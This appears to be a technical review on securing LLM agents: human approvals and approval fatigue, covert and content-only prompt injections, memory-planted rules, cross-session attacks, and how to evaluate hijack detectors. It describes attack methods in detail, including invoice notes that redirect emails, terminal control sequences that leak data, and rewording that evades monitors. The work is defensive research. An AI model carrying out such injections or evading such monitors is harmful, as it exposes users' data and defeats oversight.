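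*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested a similar difference on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent has put raw invoice rows in the file. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
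| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, linked into a statement of the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from linking the facts is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each of the last two prompts. Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions, so the prompt shouldn't be the only protection when an action is irreversible.

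### Limiting what an approval covers

The unsigned course page recommends a time limit on approvals, and Kodathala and colleagues give a firmer basis for one. They draw on European payment rules, under which a customer's authentication code is valid only for the amount and payee the customer saw. Their design adds an expiry time, single use and a cap on requests, each of which prevents a different failure.

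| Limit | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Exact tool and arguments | The user approves an email to themselves, and the agent adds "audit" before sending it |
| Current state | The user approves a file, and the agent then adds bank details under the same file name |
| One use | The agent retries an approved payment and pays an invoice twice |
| Expiry | The agent uses Monday's approval on Friday, when the user would no longer agree |
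| One task | Permission to send the auditors an invoice report also covers a later payroll report |
| Cap on requests | The agent keeps asking until the user gives in |

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) covers the second case by cancelling an approval if the target, a value or the state of the task has changed. In *Agenra* (2026), an approval works once, within the same task, and is used up even if the tool fails. This prevents a double payment when a tool reports an error after sending the money, but the agent also has to ask for approval again after every genuine failure.

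These failures are realistic. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten programs for running agents and were able to test eight for this problem. In four of the eight, an action could be changed after it was approved but before it ran. In their scripted attacks, approvals without these limits let through every attempt to swap an action, reuse an approval or stretch its scope, while the design they proposed blocked every attempt.

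Model-based monitors make a related mistake. Anthropic found that in most cases where Claude Code's monitor missed a dangerous action, the monitor had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat approval of an earlier, similar action as permission for the new one.

The evidence for tying each approval to one action is stronger than the evidence for a time limit. No published experiment with people seems to have measured whether time limits reduce harm, or how long an approval should last. Short limits also produce more prompts, and users may respond by granting broad permissions. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

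### Approval fatigue

If an agent makes 200 tool calls a day and the monitor sends 5% of them to the user, the user is interrupted 10 times a day. At about 33 seconds each, the median for the most informative prompt in the volunteer study, the interruptions take about five and a half minutes in total. That is manageable, but if attacks are rare, nearly all ten requests will be harmless and the user will learn to expect harmless requests.

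Many agents ask for approval much more often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 15 commercial systems that do so during a task and found that most ask about single commands or calls. If all 200 calls needed approval, the user would have answered 50 prompts a quarter of the way through the day.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic ran this study in support of its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, though that makes it harder to explain the decline during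 a session than the low overall rate.

Research on older software found similar habits. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell in which people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate. It also cites Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study of browser warnings, which found that a warning's design strongly affects whether it works.

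How often people encounter attacks probably also affects how often they refuse them. In the volunteer study, half of the requests were unsafe, and people using the short description refused 45% of the unsafe ones. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones and refused it far less often. The tasks were different, but the testers' situation is closer to real work, so the volunteer study probably overstates how well any of its prompts would perform in an office.

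An agent can prompt the user less often by asking for approval of a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. They presumably reject some plans because of their quality, so the 39% figure doesn't prove that users check plans for danger. A plan approved at the start of the invoice task also couldn't cover an address the agent found later.

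Having users write the rules in advance may work less well than asking them to approve actions as they come up. In the initial sample of 94 people in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), policies written beforehand blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approval during the task did. Only 16 of the 94 were in the policy group, so the size of the gap is uncertain. People who approved actions during the task still accepted 40.3% of those that went beyond it.

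The system should probably resolve what it can and ask the user only about irreversible actions that the goal record leaves open. It also has to watch for agents that ask too often, because a hijacked agent can wear its user down on purpose. Kodathala and colleagues found that none of the seven programs they could test for this limited repeated requests within a run. Their own design does, but flooding a simulated human approver with requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. The system should therefore stop the agent after a few refusals, because a user who has refused five requests may approve the sixth.

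## Attacks that fit the goal or outlast the session

In the four cases below, a monitor with an accurate goal record and a working pattern matcher can still miss the attack, because the attack breaks an assumption behind them.

### Harm in the answer

Suppose the note in the invoice tells the agent to leave that supplier out of the list of mismatches and doesn't mention an "audit" address. The agent makes the same five calls as in an honest run, and the email goes only to the employee. The goal record permits every call, and no private data leaves the company. But the report is wrong, so the company may pay an inflated invoice.

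Alignment checks and attack patterns both rely on harm appearing as an action. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) separates injections that change which actions an agent takes from "content-only" ones, which change only the arguments or the answer. In one example, a user asks for a summary of a $500 invoice, and a planted instruction tells the agent to report $50. A defence that fixes the agent's plan in advance doesn't prevent this, because the agent still follows the plan.

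An agent's answer can also trigger an action outside the agent. Chang and colleagues describe a publicly documented attack in which text in a spreadsheet made a command-line assistant print customer data inside a control sequence. The Mac's Terminal program interpreted the sequence and sent a network request containing the data. Because the agent only wrote an answer, its trace would show no tool call that sent data. A malicious link in a summary works similarly, but the user has to click it.

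Few studies have measured how often such attacks succeed. He and colleagues excluded attacks that only changed the agent's written answer when they tested AttriGuard. Chang and colleagues compared nine benchmarks and found that content-only attacks related to the user's own topic are less common than other kinds. A low attack success rate on a standard benchmark therefore gives little information about these attacks. IntentFlow's results suggest that the problem is real, since all 24 attacks it let through changed content.

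The available defence is to check the answer against its sources. For the invoice task, an ordinary program could compare the amounts and flag any difference from the agent's list of mismatches. A prose summary is harder to check because a second model has to compare it with the source document, which contains the planted instruction. Links and control sequences are easier to handle because a program can remove them before the user sees the answer. But if the source is false, such as a web page with an invented statistic, an accurate summary of it will pass this check.

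### Attacks that leave the user's task intact

Users often rely on the agent's reply to find out that something has gone wrong, which assumes that a deviation shows. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, tested this assumption. They call a successful attack covert if the agent's final reply doesn't reveal it, and overt if it does, so

attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate

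GPT-4o sorted the attacks by reading the user's task, the attacker's goal and the final reply.

Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful attacks and found that whether the agent's final reply revealed the attack depended largely on what the agent did after completing the attacker's task. In 70.9% of the overt cases, the agent went straight to its final reply and described what it had just done. In 67.7% of the covert cases, it returned to the user's task first, and its reply was about that task. Attacks are therefore harder to notice when they let the agent finish the user's task.

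The researchers then built an attack that steers the agent back to the user's task, and tested it against five defences on 949 AgentDojo cases. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, followed by the portion of that rate that was covert.

| Defence | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% / 36.0% | 32.5% / 23.8% | 38.5% / 17.9% | 47.8% / 38.5% |
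| Classifier that blocks suspicious tool results | 12.4% / 7.6% | 7.5% / 5.2% | 9.1% / 6.0% | 6.6% / 4.6% |
| Instruction to ignore planted commands | 56.9% / 21.0% | 31.6% / 21.5% | 32.2% / 15.6% | 31.0% / 26.3% |
| Marking outside text as data | 56.3% / 36.6% | 37.1% / 26.8% | 36.3% / 15.4% | 47.8% / 40.2% |
| Repeating the user's request | 41.3% / 33.5% | 16.9% / 11.9% | 18.2% / 15.6% | 35.6% / 31.1% |
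| Task Shield | 11.2% / 10.8% | 5.2% / 4.1% | 4.0% / 3.0% | 20.2% / 17.9% |

Task Shield had the lowest attack success rate with three of the models. But with Gemini, about one attack in five succeeded, three times as many as with the classifier.

The attacks that got past Task Shield were also better hidden. Without a defence, 47% to 80% of successful attacks were covert, depending on the model. With Task Shield, the share rose for every model, and the range became 74% to 96%. This may be because Task Shield's reminders of the user's goals send the agent back to the user's task. Repeating the user's request, a simpler kind of reminder, also raised the covert share for three of the four models. An operator who judged Task Shield by the number of user complaints would therefore overestimate how well it works.

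Lee and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels against those of human reviewers and found good agreement, but not under every defence. They also tested only agents that show the user nothing but the final reply. Users who can watch the agent's steps might notice more, and others might find out later, for example from a bank statement.

The original invoice attack is covert in the same sense, because the employee gets a correct report and the agent's reply probably won't mention the copy to "audit". Chang and colleagues argue that reviewers have to check both whether the agent finished the task and what else it did. Trusted software could help by using the trace to add a list of effects to the reply, such as "sent one email to two addresses, one of them outside the company". The list would come too late to stop the email, but it would let the company warn its suppliers the same day.

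### When the user is the attacker

Alignment checks also assume that the user is honest. If the user is the attacker, as in STAC, the goal record contains a cover story, and an action that fits it may still be part of the attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes operators who split attacks on about thirty organisations into small, seemingly innocent tasks for Claude Code. They told it that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic assessed that the Chinese state backed the operators. It banned the accounts it identified and developed better classifiers to flag malicious activity.

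The goal record for such a session might read "test the client's network for weaknesses". Scanning the network and collecting passwords both serve that goal, and an honest tester would ask for the same things. A pattern matcher might recognise the sequence, but it would also match an honest test. Neither defence can establish whether the client agreed to the test.

The operator therefore has to supply the standard for judging the session. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested monitors that compare users' messages with an operator's policy. One of the seven policies lets a customer support agent answer questions about products, orders and accounts, but forbids it to reveal internal systems, run code or share credentials. The benchmark, CSTM-Bench, contains 26 attacks, each spread over 20 or more sessions.

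A judge running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each session separately and at first caught all 26 attacks. A stronger model then reworded the flagged sessions, using the judge's criticisms to improve each attempt. The new versions presented the requests as authorised work, such as a scheduled test or an approved compliance exercise. The judge then caught only 14 of the attacks.

An operator's policy gives little protection if the user's messages can cause the monitor to allow an exception. But the rewording kept the web addresses, file paths and tool names that the attacks needed, so a fixed rule that lets the agent send data only to listed addresses would give the same result before and after the rewording. If a policy allows exceptions for approved work, the system should check for approval in a record the user can't edit and ignore claims of approval in the chat.

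These rules slow honest users down somewhat. A security tester would have to register each target before starting, which seems reasonable for an agent that can break into networks. The rules also miss attacks that have no forbidden effect. In one of the benchmark's attacks, the user asks many harmless questions over many sessions and pieces the answers together into sensitive information, such as a map of the company's internal systems.

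### Rules planted in memory

The defences described so far mostly judge each session on its own. Some agents keep memories between sessions, so an attacker can plant a rule in one session that takes effect in another.

In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) got agents to store a rule in memory that favoured a risky tool. They then cleared the conversation and gave the agents harmless tasks. Agents running on GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the rule in 97.2% to 100% of tests. Agents with empty or harmless memories never chose the risky tool. Planted rules that changed the order of steps, for example by putting a transfer before its audit, worked in 52.8% to 69.4% of tests.

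Diluting or summarising the memory did not reliably stop the attack. One planted rule among 100 harmless entries still worked at least 91.7% of the time. Summarising conversations before storing them removed over a third of the rules, but all the rest worked.

In the later session, the user's request is honest, the goal record is accurate, and the planted rule looks like one of the user's own preferences. Chang and colleagues point out that a defence that restricts untrusted text doesn't cover this case, because the rule may return from memory as trusted guidance. In a documented attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an ordinary-looking document led the assistant to store a malicious instruction that influenced later conversations. This attack was also hard to notice in the first session, because Copilot still completed the summary the user had asked for.

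Xu and colleagues tested a defence that stores the developer's rules and the user's preferences separately, and tells the agent that the rules take priority. The table shows how often the agents still chose the risky tool in two frameworks for building agents.

| Framework and defence | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, none | 100% | 97.2% | 100% |
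| LangChain, separate stores with priority | 8.3% | 2.8% | 63.9% |
| LlamaIndex, none | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |
| LlamaIndex, separate stores with priority | 5.6% | 58.3% | 100% |

The defence fails mainly when the agent has both entries in its context and follows the preference anyway. The priority is only another instruction to the model, so it would be safer to keep a provenance label on each memory and have ordinary code enforce the rules. The system could also treat a new standing rule like an edit to the goal record, which only the user or operator may make.

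### Reading many sessions together

If an attack is spread across several sessions, a monitor can read those sessions together. Azarafrooz tried two ways of doing this with the same model that had judged the sessions separately. In one, the model read every user message in order. In the other, it read from a memory that kept up to 50 of the most unusual messages. The benchmark also includes 28 harmless cases, of which 14 are ordinary and 14 resemble attacks.

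| What the model reads | Attacks caught | Attacks caught after rewording | False alarms, ordinary cases | False alarms, attack-like cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Every message | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| A memory of 50 entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

After the rewording, the judge that read all the sessions together caught 5 of the 12 attacks that the single-session judge missed. But it also missed 6 that the single-session judge caught, because a few suspicious sessions no longer stood out among dozens that looked authorised. All the text fitted easily into the model's context, so no messages were cut off. Joining the messages also creates a new risk, because pieces that are harmless separately can combine into an instruction to the monitor.

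The memory did best, but the reason isn't clear. By Azarafrooz's counts, the original attacks contain 22 to 40 messages each, so a memory with 50 places may not have had to drop many. That version also used a different prompt. The rewording targeted only the single-session judge, so the 19 may not hold against an attacker who adapts to the memory.

### Linking attacks across agents

An attacker can also approach several agents separately, so that each agent's history contains only one attempt. In *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) study a company whose independent agents share no memory but send all their traffic through one program, called a proxy. The task is to estimate whether two sessions come from the same outside attacker, using only what the proxy can observe.

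Their system gives each pair of sessions a score:

*K* = 0.6 × tool similarity + 0 × timing similarity + 0.4 × wording similarity

Tool similarity covers which tools ran, in what order, and what the agent did after an error. Wording similarity compares short runs of characters in the prompts. Park and colleagues chose the weights using labelled data and gave timing no weight because it didn't help.

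They tested the system on SCD-v1, a set of 2,000 synthetic sessions. Of these, 1,400 are harmless, 300 are isolated attacks and 300 belong to campaigns of several sessions. The system reached an AUROC of 0.82, which here is the chance that a pair from the same campaign scores above a pair from different campaigns. Detectors designed for single sessions reached at most 0.52 and language models acting as judges at most 0.51, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

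The comparison puts the alternatives at a disadvantage. A single-session detector only scores how suspicious a session is, and two equally suspicious sessions can easily have different authors. The language models received the sessions in batches of 50, so most pairs never appeared in the same batch. An unweighted mix of tool and wording similarity scored 0.825, which suggests that linking these sessions doesn't require a complex method.

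The 0.82 figure also excludes harmless traffic. When Park and colleagues ranked all 1,999,000 pairs, only 2 of the top 20 and 5 of the top 100 were real links, out of 1,728 in total. They therefore recommend filtering the sessions first and using the scores to suggest cases for an analyst to review, never to block anything automatically.

The system also relies partly on writing style. In a further test, each attacker wrote in two styles and shared each style with other attackers. On the hardest pairs, where style was misleading, the AUROC fell to 0.60. Tool similarity alone scored 0.69 on those pairs, and wording alone scored 0.27, much worse than guessing. The system could link two honest colleagues with similar habits for the same reason.

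### Following a planted file

When one session leaves a file that another session reads, the file itself connects them. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, describe a tool that records this connection inside the Linux operating system:

1. AgentLoupe reads the agent's messages to the model before encryption and the replies after decryption. It gives each independent prompt a numbered label.
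2. Programs that the agent starts inherit the label, and so do files that they write.
3. If another program later opens or runs one of those files, it receives the label too, even if the agent has long since stopped.
4. A new user prompt starts a new label with a link to the old one, so that the records of separate tasks don't merge.

In one demonstration, a session wrote a harmful instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. A later, independent session read the file and ran the planted command when the user made an ordinary request. AgentLoupe linked the command to the session that had written the file. In another demonstration, AgentLoupe traced a scheduled program's network connection back to the request that had set up the schedule. A tool that follows only the programs an agent starts would miss that connection, because the operating system's scheduler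 started the program.

AgentLoupe slowed three coding tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. Bao and colleagues demonstrated it on only two attacks and haven't measured how often it misses a link or creates a false one. Labels could spread too widely if many programs read a file the agent has changed. The tool only records what happened, so someone has to act on its findings. It can't connect attackers who use separate accounts and leave no shared file, and its labels presumably don't follow a memory stored on another company's servers.

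### Privacy and storage costs

Linking sessions requires a company to keep information it might otherwise delete. AgentLoupe captures conversations in readable form, including any confidential material, and passes the resulting records to a language model for analysis. The data in Park and colleagues' system is less revealing, but they warn that even scrambled fingerprints of a text can encode a person's or team's writing habits. They recommend limiting access, storing fingerprints instead of prompts, deleting the fingerprints of harmless sessions first, and comparing different customers' sessions only under explicit rules.

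Keeping less text also makes the links less reliable. Without the prompts, the AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.78 on SCD-v1, but it fell from 0.70 to 0.58 and from 0.66 to 0.56 on small sets of traces from two real agent frameworks.

Comparing every pair of *n* sessions takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, so 2,000 sessions require about 2 million and 20,000 require about 200 million. A company can reduce this number by comparing only sessions that another monitor has already flagged, which also lets it store less about honest users. But in 12 of Azarafrooz's 26 reworded attacks, the single-session judge flagged nothing, so filtering with that judge would have discarded every session in those attacks.

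Recording which session each memory or instruction-file entry came from is probably worthwhile. The label is small, doesn't require keeping a copy of the conversation, and helps an investigator find the session to examine. Linking people's sessions by writing style is harder to justify for an ordinary office agent, because 18 of the 20 strongest matches can be wrong. It makes more sense after a confirmed attack, when an analyst can compare one known session with the others.

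## Testing a detector and reading its results

When few sessions are hijacked, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Park and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to link attackers' sessions, and most of their strongest matches were wrong. Many published tests can't be used to estimate the share of false alarms when attacks are rare, because about half of their sessions contain an attack.

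### Choosing the test sessions

The harmless sessions in a test should resemble the ones the detector will monitor in deployment. For the accounts agent, they should include sessions with duplicate invoices, corrections and emails to new suppliers, as well as sessions from months when nothing unusual happens.

*Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) sets four conditions for admitting a harmless session to a test set. The request must make sense and the files it needs must exist. Those files must support the agent's output. The trace must be complete enough for someone to reconstruct the run. The agent must not have had access to answer keys or other signs of a test. The conditions don't restrict the order of the agent's actions, which is sensible because keeping only tidy runs would make false alarms look rarer than they are.

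The test also needs harmless sessions that look like attacks, and sessions in which the agent resisted an attack. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend a separate false-positive rate for each type of session, because detectors fail on each type for different reasons.

Small or narrow tests can miss false alarms. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026), a defence called MAGE caused unnecessary refusals in none of 20 harmless file tasks, but in 3 of 10 database tasks and 2 of 10 command-line tasks. A test on the file tasks alone would have found no false alarms. Even a larger test with no false alarms leaves some doubt. *AgentShield* (2026) reports none in 485 trials for one of its checks, with a 95% confidence interval that extends to 0.79%, or about eight false alarms per 1,000 trials.

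Most detectors produce a score, and their developers choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. If they choose it after seeing the results, they can pick a value that happens to suit the test sessions. They should set the threshold on separate data and keep it fixed during the test.

The results should include missed attacks, false alarms, utility, delay and the share of cases the system sends to a person. *Token-Flow Firewall* (2026) tested several defences on 38 harmless cases and found that three of the defences sent every case to a person. Such a defence may block little harmless work, but somebody has to review every case.

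### Why most alarms can be false

Precision, the share of flagged sessions that are real attacks, depends on how common attacks are:

precision = *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

where *p* is the share of sessions that are attacked, *T* is the detection rate and *F* is the false-positive rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sessions are attacked, and a detector catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless sessions. It raises 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so its precision is about 25%. The table shows the same detector at other attack rates.

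| Share of sessions attacked | Correct alarms per 1,000 sessions | False alarms per 1,000 sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 50 | 1.6% |

The false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.6% for half the alarms to be correct at a 2% attack rate. Catching more attacks would help much less, since precision would rise only to 29% even if the detector caught all 20.

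AUROC doesn't show this effect. It compares a random attack with a random harmless session, so it stays the same however rare attacks become.

The same calculation gives lower precision for published detectors when attacks are rare. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe Meta's benchmark for AlignmentCheck, which has 300 harmless and 300 malicious scenarios. With a detection rate of 83% and a false-positive rate of 2.5%, precision would be 97% on that even mix and 40% at a 2% attack rate. DriftNet's precision was 98.2% in a test where 45% of the sessions were attacks. With the same error rates, it would be about 58% at a 2% attack rate.

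Whether it is good enough for 25% of alarms to be correct depends on what happens after an alarm. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check each one, the 65 alarms in the example take nearly 11 hours, including about eight hours on harmless sessions. A company might accept that to find 16 hijacked agents, but it would probably not accept a system that automatically cancelled 49 harmless sessions to stop 16 attacks.

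### An audit of eleven evaluations

The fullest study of these problems, *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, October 2026), audited eleven evaluations of detectors that work on agent traces, including Agent-Sentry, DriftNet and LlamaFirewall. In test sets that mixed benign examples with attacks or other anomalies, the latter made up 16% to 86% of the examples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold, and six did not test on a second benchmark or data source. The researchers found the papers through targeted searches, so they may have missed some.

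They then ran the missing tests. They trained simple detectors on AgentDrift's synthetic traces and set each threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. The test set contained 831 hijacked and 825 harmless sessions, and 225 of the harmless ones were look-alikes. They also ran AlignmentCheck, which compares each action with the user's request, with its own decision rule and without training it. The precision column uses these error rates to estimate what share of flagged sessions would be real attacks if 2% of all sessions were attacked.

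| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only, such as session length | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Behaviour and counts of each tool | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Behaviour and order of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Words in the full text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% (at least 77.1%) |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
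| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

Despite its AUROC of 0.879, that detector would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct one. If only one session in 1,000 were attacked, its precision would be 0.4%.

The choice of harmless sessions also greatly affected the results. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of look-alikes. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if the harmless sessions were all ordinary and 3.9% if they were all look-alikes. A developer could therefore triple the reported precision by testing on ordinary sessions instead of look-alikes.

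The word-based detector's near-perfect score mostly reflects how the traces were made. For example, "2026" appears in 74.2% of the ordinary harmless traces used for training but only 4.6% of the attacks. Removing all digits barely changed the score, because many other words also distinguish the two classes. A reimplementation of DriftNet's design, which also uses the text, scored almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.998.

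### When the tools are unfamiliar

Companies replace their software, so a detector will have to handle tools that weren't in its training data. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding tool names during the test. The table shows the results when the detector recognised every tool and when it recognised none.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, none known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
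|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Behaviour and counts of each tool | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Behaviour and order of tools | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The ranking reversed completely, with the detector that relied most on tools falling from best to worst and the one that ignored them becoming the best. The detector with tool counts had already lost its advantage over the behaviour-only one when about half of the tool calls used unfamiliar tools.

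The cause is that when every tool is unfamiliar, all the tool counts are zero, which never happened in the detectors' training data. For the detector that uses counts, this shifts every session's score by the same amount towards "attack", which explains the extra false alarms. The ranking of sessions then depends only on behaviour, but the detector learned its behaviour weights together with the tool counts, and they work less well alone.

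The detector that uses the order of tools replaces every unfamiliar tool name with the same "unknown" symbol. That symbol never appeared in the training sessions, so the detector didn't learn how to handle it.

Hiding a random 20% of tool names during training largely solves this. With only unfamiliar tools, the order-based detector's AUROC rose from 0.674 to 0.794, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%. Its accuracy on familiar tools did not fall.

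The reversal may be less common outside synthetic data. In a similar test on recorded AgentDojo sessions, the detector with tool counts didn't consistently do worse than the behaviour-only detector.

Even a detector that doesn't depend on a fixed list of tools may need a new threshold for a new kind of work. The DriftNet reimplementation doesn't use such a list, and it still ranked sessions well when the researchers tested it on a kind of work left out of its training. But its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% for medical, coding and web agents, and it caught only 34.5% of attacks for banking agents and 62.0% for email agents. A company can adjust the threshold using its own sessions, but it needs some labelled examples to know how many attacks the new setting misses.

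### From one benchmark to another

The researchers also tested the AgentDrift-trained detectors on 2,686 recorded AgentDojo sessions, 392 of them harmless. None of the detectors ranked the sessions better than chance; their AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.52. The detector with tool counts flagged 22.5% of the hijacked sessions and 22.4% of the harmless ones.

The AgentDojo sessions weren't unusually hard to classify. When the researchers trained the same kinds of detector on other AgentDojo tasks, their AUROCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.996. But the best one, the word-based detector, had mostly learned to recognise AgentDojo's attack texts. Five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and none of the harmless ones, so searching for them gives an AUROC of 0.998. They also appear in 94.7% of the sessions where the attack failed, so searching for them doesn't show whether the agent was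 hijacked or resisted.

AlignmentCheck did much better on AgentDojo than the detectors trained on AgentDrift, with an AUROC of 0.930 using Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 using Claude Sonnet 5.5. It isn't trained on traces from either benchmark and never reads the planted text, so it can't rely on that text's wording. This is good evidence that comparing actions with the user's goal works, although Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it using those results.

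A good ranking still didn't produce usable alarms. With Llama, AlignmentCheck's decision rule flagged 90.0% of the hijacked AgentDojo sessions but also 17.3% of the harmless ones, so its precision would be 9.6% if 2% of sessions were attacks. With Claude, it flagged only 3.8% of the harmless sessions, which raised precision to 32.0%. But Claude's false-positive rate on AgentDrift was 31.3%, which an operator couldn't have predicted from the AgentDojo result.

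These figures come from a different LlamaFirewall setup than the one Meta deploys. The researchers left out PromptGuard, used different models from Meta's defaults, and gave AlignmentCheck no record of the agent's reasoning, which it normally reads. They also scored sessions after the fact, so an attack counted as caught was identified but not prevented. Because AgentDrift and AgentDojo differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definition of a hijacked session, the study can't show which difference made the trained detectors fail.

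Abbasi and colleagues make seven recommendations for people who test detectors:

1. Report precision at several stated attack rates, such as 1% to 10%, alongside AUROC and an average precision adjusted to those rates.
2. Describe the harmless sessions behind each precision figure, and give separate results for each type of harmless session and attack.
3. Report what share of the test's tool calls use familiar tools, and include a test with many new ones.
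4. Fix thresholds without using test data, and hide some tool names in training if the detector will meet new tools.
5. Include a simple text-based detector for comparison, and vary anything an attacker controls, such as the length of tool results.
6. When testing on a second benchmark, also train a detector on that benchmark to check that the task is learnable, and state how the test counts failed attacks.
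7. Test ready-made monitors in the same way, including their built-in decision rule.

Their own experiments support most of this list well. The advice about hiding tool names has the narrowest support, because it rests on synthetic traces from one benchmark.

### Attackers who adapt

A test with fixed attacks gives the attacker no chance to respond to the defence. A real attacker whose note fails can reword it and send another invoice, so the test tends to overstate protection against attackers who learn from failure.

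In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

A simple change to an attack can hide it from a detector. When Abbasi and colleagues altered the length of the planted tool results, the detector that used tool counts fell from catching 77.1% of attacks to catching 3.3%, and the one that used the order of tools caught none. They didn't check whether the altered attacks would still fool an agent.

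Only one of the eleven evaluations in the audit, Praetor's, included adaptive attackers. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes Praetor as a firewall that learns the allowed order of tool calls from an agent's harmless traces. It identifies each position in a session by the current tool and the three before it. It also learns limits for each argument: a range for numbers, a list of allowed values for categories, and a minimum similarity in meaning for text. It blocks any call that breaks the learned order or these limits.

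The table shows how often attacks succeeded. The fixed attacks come from Agent Security Bench.

| Test | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, no defence, three structured jobs | 79.0% |
| Fixed attacks, Aegis (a rival that mostly checks calls one at a time), same jobs | 12.8% |
| Fixed attacks, Praetor, same jobs | 2.2% |
| Fixed attacks, Praetor, travel planning | 8.6% |
| Fixed attacks, Praetor, research | 12.6% |
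| Attacker has 90% of the harmless traces | 0.8% |
| Attacker gets 100 "allowed" or "blocked" answers per target | 1.2% |

Praetor works less well for travel planning and research because those agents do more varied work, so it has to permit more sequences.

The rates for adaptive attackers are surprisingly low, because an attacker who adapts can always reuse the fixed attacks and so should do at least as well as one who doesn't. The lower rates suggest that these attackers were weak or that the tests differed in other ways. The test with 90% of the traces covered only a customer service agent, for example, while the 2.2% is an average over three jobs. The attackers were also programs rather than people, and they had small budgets.

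Praetor did worse in another experiment, where a program replaced words in the arguments with synonyms. Of the 500 altered versions, 18% passed the check on meaning. Requiring an exact match for sensitive arguments cut this to 0.4%, but this works only if the operator lists every sensitive argument. Dang concludes that the defence ultimately depends on exact matching.

The same is true in the invoice example, where the order of the tools doesn't reveal the attack. Praetor would reliably stop the "audit" copy only if the operator required recipients to match a known address exactly, which would also block legitimate new recipients.

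Praetor initially added 2.2 milliseconds per call and caused 2 of 100 harmless tasks to fail by blocking a call they needed. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is wide, from 0.2% to 7.0%. When Dang replaced 20% of the agent's tools, 24.0% of harmless tasks failed. An update with 350 sequences approved by people reduced this to 3.8%. Dang estimates that an analyst would need 8.75 hours to approve the sequences.

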